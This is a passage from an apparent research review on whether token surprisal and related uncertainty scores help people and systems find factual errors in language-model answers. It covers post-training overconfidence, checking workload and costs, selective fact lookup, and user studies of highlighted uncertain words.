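Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this change on a larger scale in *The Alignment Paradox*. They tested five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each, on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The models always generated the most probable token. An answer's score was the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so a score of 0.95 means an average surprisal of 0.07 bits per token.

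The base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a score of 0.95 or higher. The post-trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. Two annotators checked 500 of these and confirmed that 493 were factual errors.

Someone who accepts every answer above 0.95 needs to know what share of the accepted answers are wrong. The counts in the main table give these rates:

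| Model | Accepted answers that are wrong, base | Accepted answers that are wrong, post-trained | Share of all post-trained errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 10.7% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.2% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% | 16.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% | 12.8% |

For the base models, a score of 0.95 corresponded to roughly a 95% chance of being correct. For three of the post-trained models, about a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong. Post-training increased the error rate less than the number of errors because it also pushed many more correct answers above the threshold. After post-training, LLaMA-3.1-8B had 3.9 times as many accepted answers and an error rate 4.1 times as high among them, resulting in 15.7 times as many errors.

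The last column is better news for a checker. Even after post-training, more than 80% of each model's errors scored below 0.95.

All the paper's tables show a large increase in confident errors from base model to finished assistant, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the tables give different counts for the same models. The base LLaMA-3.1-8B makes 38 confident errors in the main table, 23 in a breakdown by question set and 63 in a comparison of training stages. Post-training raises Qwen3-8B's count from 50 to 1,768 in the main table, a factor of 35, but from 92 to 924 in the breakdown, a factor of ten. The main table and the breakdown also differ on whether post-training made the models more or less accurate, and the paper doesn't reconcile them. For the four pairs of base and post-trained models that appear in both, the breakdown implies that 6% to 15% of the post-trained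 models' accepted answers were wrong, compared with about 1% or less of the base models'.

### Where the extra confidence comes from

Some of the increase comes from the chat format, the standard wrapping around a user's question. When Huang and colleagues gave the post-trained Mistral-7B bare questions instead, its confident errors fell by 47%, from 1,630 to 864, against 63 for the base model. Removing the format cut confident errors by 59% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for LLaMA-3-8B. The remaining errors were still 4 to 14 times the base level, so changes to the models' weights also contribute. Huang and colleagues conclude that these changes account for most of the increase, but their counts don't support this for Qwen3-8B or LLaMA-3-8B.

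The researchers also tested LLaMA-3.1-8B at successive stages of Tülu 3, a published training recipe whose intermediate models are available. The base model made 63 confident errors. Training on example conversations raised this to 258, training on preferences between pairs of answers to 621, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to 852. Over these stages, entropy at the first token of the answer fell by almost half.

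The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rewards the model for widening the gap in probability between a preferred answer and a rejected one, however large the gap already is. Huang and colleagues tried capping the gap, with a lower cap where the original model was uncertain. After eight passes through the training data, the capped version of Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors and the ordinary version made 2,409. After one pass the difference was only 39 errors, so the cap mainly prevents damage from prolonged training.

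Most of the confident errors are familiar names given instead of the correct ones. Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon, the largest city in Saskatchewan, as the province's capital instead of Regina, with a score of 0.987. It also credited *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* to Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré, with a score of 0.995. In the sample of 500, 44% of the errors were closely related to the right answer within the same subject, and 32% were more famous or typical examples of the same kind of thing.

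### A failed threshold and a failed ranking

A probability threshold can stop catching errors even when surprisal still ranks wrong answers above correct ones. Suppose a base model gives its correct answers a probability of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.4, and post-training raises these to 0.99 and 0.96. A rule that accepts everything above 0.95 now accepts every error. But the wrong answers still have higher surprisal, so someone who checks the highest-surprisal answers first will still find the errors first. If post-training had raised both probabilities to 0.99, neither the ranking nor a new threshold could separate the wrong answers from the correct ones.

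Huang and colleagues' main table mostly shows that a threshold failed. For the post-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B, 49% of correct answers and only 5% of wrong ones scored at least 0.95. Splitting the answers at 0.95 and counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.72. The same calculation gives between 0.67 and 0.77 for the other four post-trained models. A full ranking could also use differences within each group and would probably do better. For instance, Gabriel and Wang's first-token score had an average AUROC of 0.82 on short questions to post-trained models.

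One result appears to contradict this. Huang and colleagues write that semantic entropy told correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51, close to chance, on post-trained models. The 0.51 probably covers only answers that scored at least 0.95, since the text around it discusses no others. No table contains it, but the closest figures in the appendix, 0.535 and 0.516, come from 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, all above 0.95. Those figures are for a related method that measures agreement between ten sampled answers. If the 0.78 covers all answers, it isn't comparable with the 0.51.

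It makes sense that sampling would fail to catch confident errors, since the sampled answers mostly agree whether they are right or wrong. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to questions that had produced confident errors, the post-trained Mistral-7B repeated the same wrong answer 68% of the time and Qwen3-8B 72%.

Surprisal still contains some information here. Among the same 1,000 answers per model, the ordinary probability score had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B. The practical gain was small. Rejecting the least confident fifth of each model's accepted answers raised accuracy among the rest from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B. An entropy threshold that kept at least 97% of the correct confident answers removed only 5% to 8% of the confident errors, compared with up to 3% for random removal.

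After post-training, the surprisal threshold works badly. Ranking answers by surprisal still works overall, but only weakly among the most confident answers. A checker can correct the threshold by measuring the error rate on a labelled sample from the same model and choosing a new cutoff, but this doesn't improve the ranking among the most confident answers.

### Larger and newer models

Increasing a model's size doesn't appear to solve the problem by itself, though the tests cover a narrow range of sizes. Simhi and colleagues found that Gemma-2-27B's errors were made with as much confidence as those of the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more. Huang and colleagues' main table shows nearly the same error rate among accepted answers for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. The GPT-4 charts concern a much larger model, but they date from 2023 and cover only multiple-choice questions. The best evidence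 on ranking from a larger post-trained model is still Obeso and colleagues' test of Llama-3.3-70B, in which surprisal ranked errors moderately well.

Neither Simhi and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested a leading model of 2026. A proper test would need the model's token probabilities and labelled claims from its ordinary answers. It would also need the base version to isolate the effect of post-training. The test would have to include models that reason before they answer, because that reasoning may already determine the wording of the answer.

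The 0.95 threshold can't be applied unchanged to long answers either. One post-trained Mistral model in the comparison of training stages appeared to make only 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for its base model. It answered in full sentences of about 11 tokens, and ordinary uncertainty about words like "the" and "official" lowered its average probability. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the same model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model made 1,341.

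## What a checker gains by following surprisal

A score's recall and precision determine how much work it gives a checker:

share flagged = recall × share of units that are false / precision

For surprisal on the ChatGPT biographies of Yeh and colleagues, this is 0.74 × 0.15 / 0.18, or 62%. In a biography with 120 units, 18 of them false, the checker would look up 74 units and find 13 of the false ones. Picking 74 units at random would find about 11. Here is the same calculation for the other scores, each at the threshold that best balances precision and recall:

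| Score | Units flagged | False units found | Found by checking as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 74 (62%) | 13 | 11 |
| Entropy | 91 (76%) | 15 | 14 |
| SAR | 35 (29%) | 9 | 5 |
| Focus | 31 (26%) | 12 | 5 |

A checker with time for only twenty units would find three false ones by choosing at random, three or four by following surprisal, and about eight by following Focus. The estimates for surprisal and Focus assume that precision among the twenty units is close to precision at the best threshold.

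Random checking is a weak baseline, though, because nobody would look up "he" or a comma. Suppose again that 60 of the 120 units are correct function words or punctuation marks. A checker who skipped those and looked up the rest would find all 18 false units in 60 checks, fewer than the 74 needed when following surprisal. Focus does better than this rule. It finds 12 false units in 31 checks, while checking 31 of the remaining 60 units at random would find about nine.

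### Checking all the names and numbers

Another rule that needs no probabilities is to check every proper noun and number. These make up 23% of the words in the biographies, and about 32% of them belong to false units, compared with a little over a fifth of all words. Following this rule therefore finds words in false units about one and a half times as often as random checking. Following surprisal finds false units only 1.2 times as often as random checking (18% against 15%).

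The rule still misses about two thirds of the false words, many of them common nouns. Checking common nouns as well raises the workload to 40% of the words and catches about 60% of the false ones. These figures count words rather than units, so they are only roughly comparable with the table.

Surprisal may be more useful after this rule than in place of it. The items that Obeso and colleagues scored were already names, dates, quantities and citations, so their results show what surprisal adds once a checker has set the other words aside. Take 1,000 such items from Llama-3.3-70B's long answers and assume that 200 are false. At a 10% false-alarm rate, any score flags 80 of the 800 correct items. Surprisal also flags 30% of the false ones, and the best probe flags 72%:

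| Policy | Items checked | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Check 140 at random | 140 | 28 | 172 |
| Check what surprisal flags | 140 | 60 | 140 |
| Check 225 at random | 225 | 45 | 155 |
| Check what the best probe flags | 225 | 145 | 55 |

Surprisal finds about twice as many errors as random checking for the same work. The probe flags more items than surprisal does, and a larger share of its flags are errors. A checker who picked 140 of its 225 flags at random would find about 90 errors. Semantic entropy caught 78 of the 200 errors (39%) at this false-alarm rate, but it required ten extra continuations per item.

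When errors are rare, surprisal has a larger relative advantage over random checking, but the checker spends nearly all the time confirming correct statements. If only 20 of the 1,000 items are false, surprisal flags 104 items, six of them false. The checker then does about 17 checks per error found, compared with 50 for random checking.

### What an error costs

None of these counts distinguishes a wrong hobby from a wrong dose. If a check always reveals an error, it is worth making when:

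probability that the item is false × cost of the error > cost of the check

In the example with 200 errors, an item that surprisal flags has a 43% chance of being false, and an item it leaves unflagged has a 16% chance. A flag therefore changes the decision only when an error costs between 2.3 and 6.1 times as much as a check. Below that range, even flagged items aren't worth checking, and above it, even unflagged ones are. For the best probe, the range runs from 1.6 to 14, because its flags separate the items more sharply. (A checker who used the scores themselves instead of a single cutoff would have a wider range in both cases.)

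When time is short, the checker can rank items by the probability of an error times the harm it would do. Suppose a wrong appointment in a patient's letter is as bad as wasting ten checks, and a wrong dose is as bad as wasting 1,000. An unflagged dose then scores 0.16 × 1,000 = 160, and a flagged appointment scores 0.43 × 10 = 4.3. The dose comes first, and no plausible surprisal for the appointment would change that. Surprisal is more useful for choosing among items whose errors would do similar harm, such as forty citations in a literature review.

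The checker can also make mistakes, so checking everything may do harm. If Obeso and colleagues' automatic labeller checked all 1,000 items at its measured rates (81% of errors caught, 15.8% of correct items rejected), it would catch 161 of the 200 errors, miss 39 and reject 126 correct statements. Missed errors and wrong rejections would total 165. If it checked only the 140 items that surprisal flags, it would miss 152 errors and reject about 13 correct statements, which is again about 165 in total, but it would check only about a seventh as many items. If it checked the items flagged by the best probe instead, the total would be about 96.

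This calculation counts rejecting a true claim as being just as bad as missing a false one, and it assumes that the labeller's mistakes don't depend on surprisal. The second assumption is doubtful, since obscure facts are both surprising and hard to confirm. A more accurate checker would also make full checking look better. Still, the calculation gives a reason to check selectively even when lookups are free.

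### Looking up only the doubtful parts

Several systems use a model's uncertainty to decide what to look up. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney et al., 2023) proposed validating the low-confidence parts of an answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Self-Refinement-Enhanced Knowledge Retrieval* (Niu, Li et al., 2024) applied a similar idea to medical questions and measured the time it saved.

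The Re-KGR system works on finished answers from LLaMA-7b, an early open model. It looks for tokens whose uncertainty is unusual for their sentence, measured by entropy, the highest probability at that position, or the difference between the predictions of the model's last and earlier layers. A language model then breaks the answer into simple claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The system checks only the claims that contain one of these tokens against a medical database, and replaces any that don't closely match an entry.

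GPT-4 graded the truthfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The researchers tested the system with ordinary LLaMA-7b and with DoLa, a way of generating text from the same model that is meant to reduce errors:

| Model | No lookup | Look up every fact | Look up uncertain facts | Lookup time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7b | 0.527 | 0.518 | 0.537 | 65 seconds, cut to 16 |
| LLaMA-7b with DoLa | 0.591 | 0.600 | 0.610 | 71 seconds, cut to 26 |

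Selective lookup cut the time by 63% to 75%. With ordinary LLaMA-7b, looking up every fact produced less truthful answers than looking up none. Niu and colleagues suggest that unnecessary lookups can introduce errors into statements that were already right, as when the system matches a vague fact about breast cancer to the wrong entry. A fallible checker does the same harm in the calculation above.

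The differences in truthfulness between selective and full lookup are small, at most 0.02. The comparison also lacks a system that looks up the same number of facts chosen at random. Any rule that skips most facts will save most of the time and avoid most of the bad corrections, so the results show that doing fewer lookups helped, but not that uncertainty is a good way to choose which facts to look up.

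### When people see the uncertain words

A program can act on every flag in the same way, but a person has to notice the flag, work out what it means and decide whether to act on it. Experiments with highlighted text have had mixed results.

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with a flawed solution by Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. For each programmer, one solution had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens that Codex had given a probability below 0.694, and one had highlights on tokens that most earlier programmers had changed when fixing it. Both kinds of highlighting marked about the same amount of text.

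Low-probability highlights didn't help. The programmers took 9.6 minutes on average with them, 9.3 minutes with no highlights and 8.6 minutes with highlights of likely edits. They passed 30%, 38% and 50% of the tests respectively, although these differences weren't statistically reliable. Most programmers reached the ten-minute limit with low-probability highlights and with no highlights, but not with highlights of likely edits. The limit probably hid some of the difference in speed.

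One task explains much of this result. To pass the tests for a program that converts numbers to base 7, the programmer only had to delete a "0". The highlights of likely edits marked that character and nothing else. The low-probability highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where the code could have continued in several ways. These are the same false alarms that a choice of topic or phrasing causes in prose. One programmer "completely ignored" the low-probability highlights because there were so many that they became noise.

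The highlights of likely edits were based on repairs people had already made to the same three programs, so they were close to an answer key. They show how much good highlights could help, but a new program would have no earlier repairs to draw on. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to predict edits from the logs of many programmers.

Highlighting helped much more in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). In one experiment, 120 people used a search tool built on GPT-3 to decide which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length. For some, the tool coloured a measurement red if its main token had a probability of 50% or less, which is a surprisal of at least 1 bit. On the task where the tool tended to give a wrong measurement, 26% of people chose the right car without colours, compared with 53% when doubtful measurements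 were red and 58% when confident ones were also green.

The colours worked by prompting people to search again. People made 2.2 searches on that task without colours, 3.0 with red alone and 3.6 with both colours, and they took longer. But the experimenters had set up the tool so that its errors would be low-confidence. They gave it the correct measurements for every query except the first in the last task, where it tended to make a mistake to which it assigned low probability. The colours also appeared only on numbers, and the user could easily ask again. The experiment shows that people will act on a good warning, but it doesn't show how often surprisal provides such a warning.

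*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found no such benefit in an experiment with ordinary errors. The 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group of 48 saw each word shaded red according to how improbable it was and could adjust the threshold for highlighting. All participants could follow links or search the web.

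People who saw the shading agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no measure of uncertainty. Agreement rose both when the model was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). Overall accuracy was about 65% in both groups, and the shading had no reliable effect on how long people took or how often they searched. Some participants said it drew their attention to what needed checking, but the averages don't show a benefit.

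A possible explanation is that the unshaded words looked more trustworthy. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they note that models are often overconfident when wrong. A wrong answer with only a few incidental words in red may look more trustworthy than one with no colours at all.

Highlighting can also make people too cautious. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to solve logic problems from a law-school entrance test and to estimate how many beans were in a jar. People answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the advice with tokens highlighted in dark red if their probability was below about 37%, and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%.

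On the logic problems, people who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own answer 62% of the time with highlights and 44% without. When the advice was right, they adopted it 52% of the time with highlights and 66% without, though this difference wasn't statistically reliable. The highlights seemed to lower trust in all the advice rather than help people tell good advice from bad. They also took longer to read and made the model seem less accurate. A plain reminder to verify the answer did better on these problems. With it, people kept their own answer against wrong advice 56% of the time and adopted right advice 71% of the time.

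Bo and colleagues asked people not to use outside sources, so nobody could look up a highlighted claim. Their experiment measures whether highlights improve a reader's judgement, which is harder than showing the reader what to look up.

### Professional translators

Trained checkers might use highlights better than the general public. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 professional translators who corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. One kind of highlight was based on the translation model's uncertainty. The researchers ran the model ten times, switching off different parts at random each time, and highlighted the words whose log probability varied most. This measures how much the surprisal varies rather than how high it is.

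These highlights were somewhat better than random marks at finding text that translators would change. Translators who worked without highlights changed 11% of the Italian characters that the method would have marked and 6% of those marked at random. For Dutch, the figures were 22% and 16%. The method also marked all 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those who saw none, depending on the kind of highlight.

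No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster, and most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors. Some called them distracting. Highlights based on changes that several earlier translators had agreed on were received little better, so greater accuracy alone may not make highlights feel useful. The translators were reading every sentence anyway, and several said they went back to checking each one after noticing errors the highlights had missed.

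That habit protects against errors in unmarked text, and it is still needed with scores that work better than surprisal. In *SpanUQ* (2026), people checked 2,000 passages by the model Qwen3-14B against outside sources. The uncertainty score came from comparing several sampled answers. Of the 291 passages with high uncertainty, 77.7% were false, but 8.6% of those with low uncertainty were false too. In these, the model had repeated the same mistake in every sample.

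Marking evidence might help readers more than marking doubt. *HoT* (2025) has a model highlight the facts in a question that support its answer. Across 240 cases, people with these highlights took nearly 25% less time to judge whether answers were right. Unlike a highlight on an improbable word, these highlights show readers where to look and what to compare.

### Access to the probabilities

Surprisal takes almost no computation once a checker has the model's probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model can get them, but only some commercial models have provided them. Vasconcelos and colleagues obtained probabilities from Codex in 2022. A year later, the researchers who ran the car experiment used GPT-3 because the newer GPT-3.5 didn't provide them. Bo and colleagues later recorded them for GPT-4o, and Villavicencio and colleagues used those of GPT-4o-mini.

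All four models that supplied probabilities come from OpenAI, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so these cases don't show what a checker can get from a leading model in late 2026. The history suggests confirming that the exact model in use provides probabilities. Access can also be partial. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked Codex for only the five most probable tokens at each position. With that output, a checker can calculate the surprisal of the token that appeared if the program also returns that token's probability, but calculating entropy requires the whole distribution.

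A checker without the original model's probabilities can run an open model over the finished text and use its surprisal instead. On the ChatGPT biographies, this did only slightly better than guessing. The probes of Obeso and colleagues lost little accuracy on other models' answers, so a trained probe on an open model may be the better choice if labelled examples are already available.

### Surprisal as a first filter

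Surprisal is most useful to an automatic system that already has the probabilities, scores only names, dates and numbers, and can look up about a seventh of them. Based on the figures for Llama-3.3-70B, that system would find about twice as many errors as random lookup, without any training data or a second model. Full verification takes much more work. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which may need several searches and calls to a language model. The system would still need a small labelled sample from the same model to set its cutoff, since post-training can make an old cutoff useless.

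The case against following surprisal is strongest when a reader treats unflagged text as checked. In the same example, 140 of the 200 errors are unflagged, and 16% of the unflagged items are false, only slightly below the 20% for all items. A reader who would have verified a dose or deadline without the filter, but skips it because it isn't flagged, could be worse off for using the filter. A rule that sends every dose and deadline for checking, whatever its surprisal, removes that danger for the items it covers.

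The checker can also use some of the available time to check a random sample of unflagged items. With time for 140 checks, checking 100 flagged items and 40 unflagged ones would find about 50 errors, 43 in the flagged items and seven in the unflagged ones. That is ten fewer than the 60 from checking only flagged items, but the 40 unflagged checks give a rough estimate of how many errors the filter misses.
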